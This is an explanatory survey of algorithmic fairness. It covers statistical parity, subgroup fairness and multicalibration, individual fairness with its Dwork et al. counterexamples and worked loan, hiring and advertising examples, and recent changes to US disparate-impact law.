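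In medicine, ignoring race can make predictions worse for everyone. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate the risk of diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race and ethnicity estimates a risk of about 1.15%, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. This model would leave out nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from screening, and send about 9% of White patients for tests that were not worthwhile for them.

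This is a strong argument against always ignoring race or sex, but it applies less well to lending. A patient with a high estimated risk gets a useful test, while a loan applicant with a high estimated risk is refused or charged a higher interest rate. A bank that used race to make its estimates more accurate could reduce a protected group's chances of getting a loan.

Unequal error rates are also weak evidence of a proxy. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not take race as an input. In 2016 Julia Angwin and co-authors reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. A model that inferred race from its other inputs could produce this gap, but so could one that estimated everyone's risk accurately, if average risk differed between the groups. In the diabetes study, the model that used race was more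 accurate, but it still missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it.

Some researchers have proposed rules that limit the indirect effects of race as well as its direct use. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object that such rules can be extremely restrictive. In many situations, one prominent version allows only an algorithm that makes the same decision about everybody.

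Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, trace part of the dispute to two ideas of what discrimination law is for. Under "anti-classification", decisions should not depend on race or sex. Under "anti-subordination", the law should break down social hierarchies, if necessary by taking race or sex into account. Keswani and Celis favour the second and point out that ignoring race or sex also hinders attempts to help. When California barred its public universities from considering race, the universities instead guaranteed places to top students from every district, but a student's district was too weak a proxy to replace race. Keswani and Celis cite a study which suggests that degree attainment and later wages fell among students from under-represented minorities.

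### Disparate-impact law after 2025

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that American disparate-impact law began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* and that Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. A worker does not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, but must first show that a particular practice causes unequal outcomes. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer people.

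The employer's defence depends on whether a feature is a proxy or a predictor. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. European law on indirect discrimination similarly accepts an "objective and reasonable" justification as a defence.

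The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. On 15 September 2025, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025), the EEOC instructed its investigators to close every pending charge that relied on the doctrine. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, criticised the agency's new approach and warned of "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools.

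On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer can justify an aptitude test or a criminal-background check by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Workers must prove that the practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative. An employer could therefore justify using almost any feature with some predictive value, however closely it correlated with race.

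Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion did not change Title VII or end private lawsuits. In October 2026, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC had voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

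Credit law, which covers the catalogue's example of a bank, has changed too. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that removed the "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission, whose official had warned about steering in 2010, has also given up disparate-impact cases.

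Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* lists what remains: Title VII, state and local law, and the use of unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. Much of the enforcement now depends on private plaintiffs, who rarely have the data to show unequal outcomes. Bommasani and colleagues could find adverse impact at pymetrics only because the company gave them its records.

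Local rules can also miss the problem. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues note that employers have some discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's guidance also appears to let an auditor combine a vendor's data from many employers, and the pymetrics models met the 80% guideline in combined data.

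## How can equal selection rates hide unfair treatment?

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, but a bank can still choose which members of a group get loans. Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but still treat people badly.

### What parity guarantees

By Proposition 3.1 of their paper, parity implies that members of S are as likely as other people to get any given outcome, and that an observer can't learn anything from the outcome about who belongs to S.

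In Dwork and co-authors' two-step scheme, the data owner assigns people to archetypes, and the bank sees only the archetypes. If the owner makes these assignments at equal rates across groups, the bank cannot devise any rule that turns away a larger share of S than of everyone else, even by exploiting redundant encoding.

Approximate parity guarantees less than Dwork and colleagues claim. Their proposition allows selection rates to differ by a small error, and puts the same limit on how much the outcome can reveal about whether a person belongs to S. The second limit fails for rare outcomes. If an advertisement reaches 2% of S and 1% of an equally large group outside it, the rates differ by only one percentage point, but two-thirds of the people who see the advertisement belong to S.

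### The right number of people, but the wrong ones

Dwork and colleagues call their first counterexample "reduced utility". In the culture of S, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance. Outside S the pattern is reversed. An organisation that wants talented people, but knows nothing about the culture of S, recruits from finance. With invented numbers, the graduates might look like this:

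| Group | Field | Graduates | Talented |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Engineering | 50 | 40 |
| S | Finance | 50 | 10 |
| Outside S | Engineering | 50 | 10 |
| Outside S | Finance | 50 | 40 |

If the organisation hires all the finance graduates, it takes 50 people from each group and satisfies parity. But only 10 of its 50 recruits from S are talented, compared with 40 of the 50 from outside S, and it has turned away the 40 talented engineers in S. Hiring engineers from S and finance graduates from elsewhere would also satisfy parity and would bring in 80 talented people instead of 50. The organisation can do this only if it knows who belongs to S, so the example is an argument against blindness to group membership as well as against relying on parity.

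Testing for equal opportunity would expose the problem, because the organisation hires 20% of the talented people in S and 80% of those outside it. But the test requires knowing how talented the rejected engineers were.

The organisation here makes an honest mistake, but in the second counterexample, the self-fulfilling prophecy, it may choose badly on purpose. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) refers to parity's "laziness" because a firm can pick men carefully and women at random and still satisfy parity.

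### Targeting part of a group

The third counterexample, "subset targeting", works because parity for a group S does not imply parity for subsets of S. Dwork and colleagues illustrate it with an advertiser interested in people with AIDS. The protected group is everyone who is HIV-positive, including those who have not developed AIDS. The counts below are invented.

| Group | People | Shown the advertisement | Share |
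|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-positive, with AIDS | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| HIV-positive, without AIDS | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| All HIV-positive | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| HIV-negative | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |

The advertiser reaches everyone with AIDS while showing the advertisement to 5% of each group. People with AIDS are 0.5% of the population but 10% of the audience. An observer who knows that someone is HIV-positive can tell whether she has AIDS from whether she was shown the advertisement.

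In the other version of the example, the advertiser wants to avoid people with AIDS. The data owner puts the same 500 people into one category, and the advertiser refuses to do business with anyone in it. This excludes every customer with AIDS but only one in twenty of the HIV-negative customers. The advertiser loses so few HIV-negative customers because few of the HIV-positive people have AIDS. If half of them did, it would lose half of its HIV-negative customers too.

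A regulator could add people with AIDS to the list of protected groups, but the advertiser could then target a subset of them. Dwork and colleagues left the problem of overlapping protected groups to future work on preferential treatment.

### Parity for many subgroups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example of unfairness to subgroups in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A population is divided equally into Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A classifier accepts every Black man and White woman and rejects every Black woman and White man. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds nothing wrong.

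They therefore require approximate parity for every subgroup in a large collection defined in advance. For each subgroup g, an auditor multiplies g's share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and the product must not exceed a tolerance γ. For Black women, the share is 0.25 and the gap is 0.5, so the product is 0.125, a large violation.

The collection cannot include every possible subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies, and someone could always define them as a group afterwards.

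Weighting by size makes the rule workable but leaves small groups exposed. In the AIDS example, the targeted subgroup is 0.5% of the population and its selection rate is 95 percentage points above the overall rate, so the product is 0.00475. The advertiser would pass if a regulator set γ at 0.01. A smaller tolerance requires more data. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2<sup>d</sup> subgroups, and the number of records needed to estimate all their selection rates to within an error ε grows as d/ε². The huge number of subgroups is therefore not a great statistical obstacle, but cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many records.

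Computation is the bigger obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, which here means finding a simple rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. If the classifier rejects Black women unusually often, "is a Black woman" is such a rule, and an auditor can use any such rule to find a badly treated subgroup. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in a reasonable time, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

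Ordinary machine learning methods often succeed on real data anyway. Kearns and colleagues used them in a game between a learner that proposes classifiers and an auditor that looks for the subgroup with the worst violation. On a data set about communities and crime, the method approximately equalised false positive rates, a related criterion, across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes.

### Accurate predictions for every subgroup

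*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) starts from predictions instead of decisions. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed. A model can be calibrated for a whole group even if its predictions don't reflect differences within that group. In the table of graduates above, a model that gives all 200 people a 50% chance of being talented is calibrated for S, for everyone else, for engineers and for finance graduates, but it does not distinguish the talented engineers in S from the other graduates.

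Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated to within an error α on every sufficiently large subgroup in a chosen collection. If the collection includes engineers in S, the model must give them a chance close to 80%. The collection can contain any subgroup that a simple enough computation can pick out from the data, whether or not it is defined by race or sex.

The algorithm starts with a rough set of predictions and looks for a subgroup on which some predicted value is wrong. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until it finds no more errors. In the worst case, the search is as hard as the one Kearns and colleagues faced. But the loss of accuracy is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any existing model has a multicalibrated counterpart whose mean squared error is at most 6α higher.

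The two approaches can conflict. If the organisation had to hire at equal rates from S and from outside it, among both engineers and finance graduates, it could not use the rule that finds 80 talented people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite this example from Dwork and colleagues to argue that forcing such equality would be unfair to qualified applicants in both groups. But multicalibration would not stop subset targeting, because predictions that were accurate for every subgroup would help an advertiser find people with AIDS.

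*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1/ε³ records are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration when the number of subgroups may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε², and the original 2018 multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration and 128 times for the original algorithm.

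*MCGrad* (2025), which describes a multicalibration system in commercial use, reports that the method previously had "little to no uptake in industry". Many engineers struggled to decide which groups to protect, so the system does not require them to specify any.

### Groups too small to check

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that an auditor may be unable to prove discrimination against a small subgroup, however badly the decision-maker treated it. Suppose a bank rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of some subgroup. If the bank had decided by coin toss, it would still have rejected all four 6% of the time, which is not rare enough for the usual 5% test. Five rejections out of five would be rare enough, at 3%. But an auditor who checked 1,000 subgroups of five people would expect to find about 31 in which everyone was rejected, even if the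 bank had decided by coin toss.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. If a subgroup's selection rate is 12 points too low and the margin of error is 9 points, the gap counts as 3 points, and if the margin is 14 points, it counts as zero. This stops a model from sacrificing accuracy to correct random noise, but a gap that counts as zero does not mean the subgroup was treated fairly. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) leaves very small subgroups out of its constraints.

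### The Pokémon Theorem

An auditor could check more fairness criteria instead of more subgroups, but Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria is enough to certify that two groups are alike in every respect.

Each criterion in the theorem requires the average of some quantity to be the same in two groups. For statistical parity, the quantity is 1 for a person the classifier selects and 0 for anyone else. Suppose everyone in one group has a credit score of 600, while half of the other group has 500 and half has 700. The average scores are equal, but a cutoff of 650 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

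The theorem assumes that the two groups' data have different distributions. It also assumes a "characteristic kernel", a mathematical device that represents different distributions as different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is a direction v in the same space, and it holds when v is at right angles to δ, written ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. For any finite set of criteria that hold, another criterion at right angles to all of them fails. The direction of δ is one such criterion, because δ is not zero when the distributions differ.

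Smola and Smola show that a longer list of criteria still helps, because the largest difference that the best m criteria can miss shrinks as m grows. These best criteria follow the main directions of variation in the data. On records from COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, two criteria left a difference too small to measure.

The theorem proves that a difference exists, but that difference may not be objectionable. If a bank's data included height, for example, the criterion "equal average height" would fail for men and women no matter how the bank made its loans. The result applies to two groups and a binary outcome, and doesn't cover individual fairness or causal definitions. Smola and Smola also point out that d checks are enough to certify a limited class of criteria, such as all weighted sums of d features. An auditor who knows which differences matter can therefore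 still check for them.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested what happens when an institution adjusts a model's outputs to improve its fairness figures. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. The college usually cannot change the model, only what it does with the predictions. McConvey and colleagues replicated one such system using records from a public college in Ontario, applied six published correction methods, and measured the results on 42,138 student records they had set aside.

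One method, which they adapted from group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP), sets separate thresholds so that the model predicts success for about half of each group's members. Another, modification with bias scores (MBS), changes selected predictions to bring groups closer to equal opportunity. The table shows the results of correcting for gender. "Flagged" students are those the model predicted would fail, and "missed" students are those who struggled although the model predicted success.

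| | Before correction | GBCP | MBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women predicted to succeed | 87.8% | 49.1% | 96.3% |
| Men predicted to succeed | 77.0% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Successful women wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| Successful men wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 36.5% | 0.5% |
| Struggling women missed | 56.1% | 12.1% | 83.7% |
| Struggling men missed | 40.6% | 11.8% | 73.4% |

GBCP came close to parity by flagging about half of all students. It missed far fewer struggling students, which would be a gain if the college had enough advisers to see everyone flagged. But McConvey and colleagues estimate that the college could handle flag rates of only about 8% to 25%, so the list would be useless for deciding whom to help first.

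MBS nearly eliminated the gap between successful men and successful women by predicting success for almost everyone. Most struggling students would then have been missing from the advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the figures on the dashboard converge while students face the same errors as before, or worse ones. The original gap between men and women was only 3.5 points, much smaller than the gap with a category of 42 students whose gender was non-binary or unrecorded.

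Two other methods helped the wrong group because, as implemented in the study, they treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. There were fewer international students than domestic ones, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all in favour of international students, and the share of struggling international students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The remaining two methods changed little.

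The study covers one college, and the authors could not compare their replica with the commercial system. They also adapted several of the methods, including GBCP, which was not originally designed for parity. The exact percentages may not carry over to other colleges, but equal rates conflict with useful predictions whenever groups succeed at different rates and the model is imperfect.

### The case for parity

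An outsider can measure parity just by counting, which is its great practical advantage. Individual fairness requires a similarity metric, and equal opportunity requires knowing who would have succeeded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends parity particularly for employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable information about true outcomes is hard to get.

Defenders of statistical parity also question the measures of qualification that make it look unfair. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) gives the standard objections to parity, that it is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. Both assume that the decision-maker can measure merit. Dwork and colleagues describe a philosophy of affirmative action in which a metric misses potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources. On that view, an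 employer should compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest people outside it, even if their scores differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified where past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, but they would not extend this to every prediction. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and a genetic test that lowered their estimated risk for the sake of equality would not help them.

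Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally talented, but an exam scores every member of one group, S, ten points too low. With the same pass mark for everyone, an employer selects 50 people outside S and only 30 in it. Requiring equal selection rates, or parity, raises the number from S to 50, and these are the 50 best members of S because the exam still ranks them correctly among themselves. Now suppose the exam underrates only those members of S who went to poor schools. Parity still gives S 50 places, but too many go to people from better schools.

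## Does treating similar people similarly prevent the six evils?

Dwork and colleagues say in their introduction that individual fairness rules out the practices in their catalogue. This is true only with a suitable similarity metric. Later in the paper, they describe a bank that meets the fairness condition and still drives away most of a protected group.

### Fairness as a linear program

The method starts from a loss function, L(x, a), which gives the cost to the decision-maker of giving outcome a to person x. A profit counts as a negative loss. The data owner then looks for the probabilities that make the average loss as small as possible, subject to the Lipschitz condition, which limits the gap between any two people's chances to the distance between them:

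minimise the average over all x of Σₐ M(x)(a) · L(x, a), subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y.

This is a linear program, because the unknown probabilities appear only in sums with fixed weights, and computers can solve linear programs efficiently. A solution always exists, since giving everyone the same probabilities meets the condition. The limit must hold for every pair, no matter how much profit breaking it would bring.

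In the following invented example, Ana and Ben are 0.3 apart, Ben and Cleo are 0.3 apart, and Ana and Cleo are 0.6 apart.

| Applicant | Bank's expected profit from a loan | Chance of a loan without the condition | Chance with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $300 | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | $100 | 100% | 70% |
| Cleo | −$200 | 0% | 40% |

The condition reduces the bank's expected profit from $400 to $290. Ben's chance falls to 70% even though he is a profitable customer. The bank could raise it only by raising Cleo's by the same amount, and each extra percentage point for Cleo loses the bank twice as much as a point for Ben earns.

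Some of this loss is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove that in some populations, any rule that meets the stricter, ratio-based version of the condition has a loss that grows with the number of dimensions in which people differ.

### Explicit discrimination, proxies and redlining

Suppose a member of S and an outsider have the same income, debts and repayment history, and the metric puts them at distance 0. They must then have the same chance of each outcome, so the bank cannot give the member a worse deal for belonging to S, which prevents blatant discrimination. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, goes through the six evils and points out that this protection disappears if the metric uses membership in S, or something correlated with it, to judge similarity.

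The same comparison blocks redundant encoding. The condition applies to people's final chances, whatever data the bank used to set them, so a bank can't get around it by inferring race from shopping habits instead of asking for it on a form. But this works only if the metric also ignores shopping habits, which is easy to arrange if they only reveal race and much harder if they also predict repayment. Eva warns that if members of S default more often, a metric built from whatever predicts default will very likely include proxies for membership in S.

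Treating similar people similarly prevents redlining only if the similarity metric ignores the address. The bank must then give two households with the same finances the same chance of a loan, even if they live on opposite sides of a red line. If the metric includes local house prices, perhaps because the house secures the loan, the bank can treat the two households differently.

### Badly chosen members and token rejectees

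In the self-fulfilling prophecy, the bank picks weaker members of S over stronger ones. The Lipschitz condition can allow this because it does not require the stronger applicant to have the higher chance of being picked. If a strong and a weak applicant in S are 0.8 apart, the bank could give the strong one a 10% chance and the weak one a 90% chance without exceeding the limit on the difference in their chances.

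The bank cannot pass over strong applicants in S if it wants to approve similar applicants outside S. Suppose it gives one such outsider a 95% chance, and he is 0.05 away from a strong applicant in S. She must then have a chance of at least 90%. The condition also stops a careless bank from choosing at random within S, because a 50% chance for everyone in S would leave her too far below him. This protection depends on a metric that places strong members of S close to strong outsiders. If all of S is far from everyone else, the bank can favour the weakest members of S and still satisfy the condition.

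Reverse tokenism becomes harder for a similar reason. A bank that cuts one excellent outsider's chance to zero must also cut the chances of everyone close to him. This protection works only if he has close peers, so the bank could still sacrifice an applicant who is unlike anybody else.

Two people are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness if someone knows the distance between them and their outcome probabilities. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any violation should produce finite evidence of this kind. A rejected applicant lacks this evidence because she sees her outcome but not its probability. An auditor would have to get the probabilities from the data owner.

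### When the groups are far apart

The remaining evil is cutting off a segment of the population in which S is over-represented. If the bank defines the segment by a trait that doesn't affect the metric, such as shopping at a discount chain, the condition prevents this too. But it still allows the bank to cut off people who are far from other people under the metric, such as those with low credit scores.

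Dwork and colleagues used the Earthmover distance to work out how unequal the results for two groups can become. The groups are like two heaps of earth of equal weight, each spread out according to where that group's members lie in the metric. The Earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose applicants have credit scores between 0 and 1, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. Half the members of S score 0.4 and half score 0.6, while half the people outside S score 0.5 and half score 0.7. Raising every score in S by 0.1 would give the two groups the same distribution, so the Earthmover distance between them is 0.1.

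The groups' selection rates can then differ by at most 10 percentage points, by Theorem 3.3 of the 2011 paper. This is because the lower half of S can be matched with the lower half of the outsiders, and the upper half with the upper half, so that matched people are 0.1 apart. Their chances of selection therefore differ by at most 0.1, and so do the groups' average chances. When no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that satisfies the condition produces a gap exactly as large as the limit. Here, the bank could give each applicant a chance equal to their score, which would select 50% of S and 60% of the outsiders. For the stricter, ratio-based version of the condition, Dwork and colleagues proved only the upper limit.

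Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only for groups that are close under the metric. The paper illustrates the problem with two clusters of people, which look like this in a population of 1,000:

| | Members of S | Outside S |
|---|---|---|
| Low-credit cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Higher-credit cluster | 10 | 810 |

People in the same cluster are very similar, and people in different clusters are about as far apart as possible. A bank shows the high-credit cluster a good loan offer and the low-credit cluster a worse one, which may seem reasonable. A bank hostile to S could replace the worse offer with an insulting message designed to drive customers away. Everyone in the low-credit cluster would see the same message, so the bank would still meet the condition. It would lose 90% of S and 10% of everyone else.

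The Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8, because 80% of S would have to move to the other cluster to match the outsiders, so the hostile message produces the largest gap the theorem allows. The message is also a clear case of the fourth evil, since S is half of the low-credit cluster but only a tenth of the population. Dwork and colleagues concede that when groups are far apart, the condition "may fail to prevent some of the unfair practices".

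Also requiring statistical parity would stop the hostile bank, but it would also stop an honest bank from using credit scores at all. Let p be the chance of seeing the good offer in the low-credit cluster and q the chance in the other. The average chance is 0.9p + 0.1q for S and 0.1p + 0.9q for everyone else. These are equal only when p = q, so the bank would have to give everyone the same chance whatever their credit.

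### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a solution that keeps parity but gives up part of the Lipschitz condition. The condition still applies between two members of S and between two outsiders, but not between a member of S and an outsider.

The method has two steps. First, the data owner randomly assigns each member of S a "counterpart" outside S. The odds must spread S evenly over the outsiders and be similar for similar members of S. Within those limits, the data owner minimizes the average distance between members of S and their counterparts. Second, the data owner runs the linear program on the outsiders alone, with a loss function that also counts the bank's gains and losses on the members of S matched to them. Each member of S gets the same treatment as her counterpart.

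In the example, the ten members of S with higher credit get counterparts with higher credit. Each of the other 90 has a one in nine chance of getting a low-credit counterpart and otherwise gets a higher-credit one. If the bank shows the good offer only to higher-credit outsiders, 90% of each group will see it. If the bank replaced the worse offer with a hostile message, 10% of each group would see the message, so the bank could no longer use it to single out S.

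This approach treats similar people differently if they belong to different groups. A low-credit outsider never sees the good offer, while a nearly identical member of S sees it 89% of the time. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation of similar treatment is no larger than the average distance between members of S and their counterparts, but in this example that distance is 0.8. The bank must also make its good offer to about 80 people whose credit would not normally qualify them for it.

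Dwork and co-authors defend the sacrifice by arguing that preferential treatment means treating the groups differently, and that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them. Their method also protects better against the self-fulfilling prophecy than parity alone. Because it keeps the distances between matched people short, it tends to match the strongest members of S with strong people outside S, and the bank cannot fill its quota for S with weak candidates.

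Dwork and colleagues suggest leaving out the bank's interests when deciding its offers to S if the bank knows little about S or has a special legal status because of past discrimination against S.

### Fair rules that combine unfairly

Individual fairness covers one decision at a time, but people face many decisions that affect one another. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that combining rules that are each fair can produce unfair results.

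Suppose two website visitors, A and B, are equally suited to a job. The job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5, which is fair. A grocery service bids for A with probability 0.8 and for B with probability 0.2, which is also fair if their interest in groceries differs enough. The page has room for one advertisement, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. If the grocery service bids with probability p and the job advertiser with probability p′, a visitor sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′.

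| | Visitor A | Visitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery service bids | 80% | 20% |
| Job advertiser bids | 50% | 50% |
| Sees the job advertisement | 10% | 40% |
| Sees it if a coin toss picks the advertiser | 25% | 25% |

Changing the rule for settling competing bids would not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any such rule and any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair combination. They also cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in which advertising intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because other advertisers were competing for the same people.

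The last row of the table shows their remedy. The website first picks an advertiser at random, regardless of who the visitor is, and lets only that advertiser bid. This restores fairness without any coordination between the two firms, but it leaves the advertising space empty more often. Visitor A's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 90% to 65%, and B's from 60% to 35%.

Using parity to fix the problem can create a new one. Suppose sellers of household goods bid heavily to advertise to new mothers, and an employer notices that its job advertisements reach too few women. It raises its bids for all women until the advertisements reach men and women at equal rates. Most of the extra advertisements go to women without children, because the employer still loses the auctions for new mothers. Comparing the rates for men and women would not reveal this gap, and the employer may not be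 allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would. Dwork and Ilvento add that keeping job advertisements from mothers for years could stall their careers.

Several decisions about the same thing can also add up to an unfair result. Suppose two students' qualifications are 0.1 apart, and every college admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.3. Each college is fair, because the probabilities differ by no more than the qualifications do. If both students apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 36% and 51%, a gap of 15 percentage points. With ten applications the gap shrinks to about 8 points, because both students are likely to get in somewhere.

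Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study what happens when one decision determines who competes in the next. For example, a company may hire a team and later promote its best performer. In one example, Alice and Frank are equally qualified, with scores of 0.8. Alice's teammates include another person with 0.8 and one with 0.7, so her chance of promotion is 35%. Frank's best teammate has 0.6, so his chance is 57%. The promotion rule is fair within each team, but it gives Alice and Frank very different chances of promotion.

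The appendix to the 2020 paper contains a second "Catalog of Evils", devoted to such pipelines:

- In "packing", the company puts talented minority employees in the same team for mutual support, and they then compete with one another for promotion.
- In "splitting", it makes each of them the star of a weak team, which costs them money if bonuses depend on the team's average performance.
- In "adversarial ranking", it pairs minority employees with slightly better colleagues from the majority, so they rarely come first.

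The company may have good intentions in the first two cases, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it does. Checking the average quality of the teams would not reveal the third case. The proposed remedy is to give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team, so that hiring remains fair under a range of pay and promotion rules that managers might choose later.

### Nobody has the metric

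All these guarantees require a metric that the data owner can use. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could build part of it. Eva objects that this leads to a regress. If a second algorithm decides who is similar, someone must check that it is fair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Different models may also predict repayment equally well while relying on different features, and each would give a different metric. Eva sees no principled way to choose among them.

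One reply is that a bank can manage without the full metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* requires experts to judge only a small random sample of pairs. The method protects sets of pairs rather than every individual pair. One set might contain all pairs made up of one qualified applicant from each of two groups. For each set, the average difference in predictions must not exceed the average distance by more than a small tolerance τ. The number of judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the method can protect a very large number of them.

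This still protects many individuals. If the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, the predictions for at least 80% of its pairs must differ by no more than 0.1. But the remaining pairs may include the person with a complaint, and sets too small to appear often in the sample get no reliable protection.

Other researchers have tried to learn the metric. In 2020 Christina Ilvento proposed asking experts whether one person is more like a second or a third, which is easier to judge than how far apart two people are. Her method also needed a few numerical distances and experts who never made mistakes when comparing people.

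Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, removed both requirements. They assume that an expert usually picks the more similar person but makes more mistakes when the choice is close. They also assume that the true distance has the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀK(x − y)),

where x and y are lists of features and K is a table of weights that determines how much each feature, or combination of features, matters. Their algorithm makes a first estimate of K from the experts' answers and then improves it step by step. They prove that the estimate approaches the true K as the number of people grows.

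The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. A model trained to be fair under the estimated metric was almost as fair under the true one, with differences below 1%. However, the researchers generated the "true" metric at random, and a computer simulation, not human experts, answered the questions. Each artificial data set had 120 people, which allows about 1.7 million questions, and the simulation answered about half of them. A real panel would answer far fewer. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that people's judgements about loans or jobs follow one.

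Olson and colleagues write that the lack of a similarity metric has kept individual fairness from being widely adopted. Recent research often works around this problem. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, calculates similarity from the distance between two records. This distance can be misleading, as *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) explains. A young, obese person and an old, fit person have very different records but may have a similar risk of stroke, so someone who understands the context has to define similarity.

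*FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks where only some of the similarity information is available. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists newer methods that can prove a deep neural network meets an individual fairness requirement, though such a proof is only as good as the metric it uses.

### Past injustice in the metric

Even an available metric can be unjust. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* gives the example of credit scores, which look objective but may reflect earlier discrimination. If past lenders gave members of S worse terms and more of them defaulted as a result, a bank could satisfy the condition while treating members of S worse than equally careful borrowers outside S. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen raise a related objection about labour markets.

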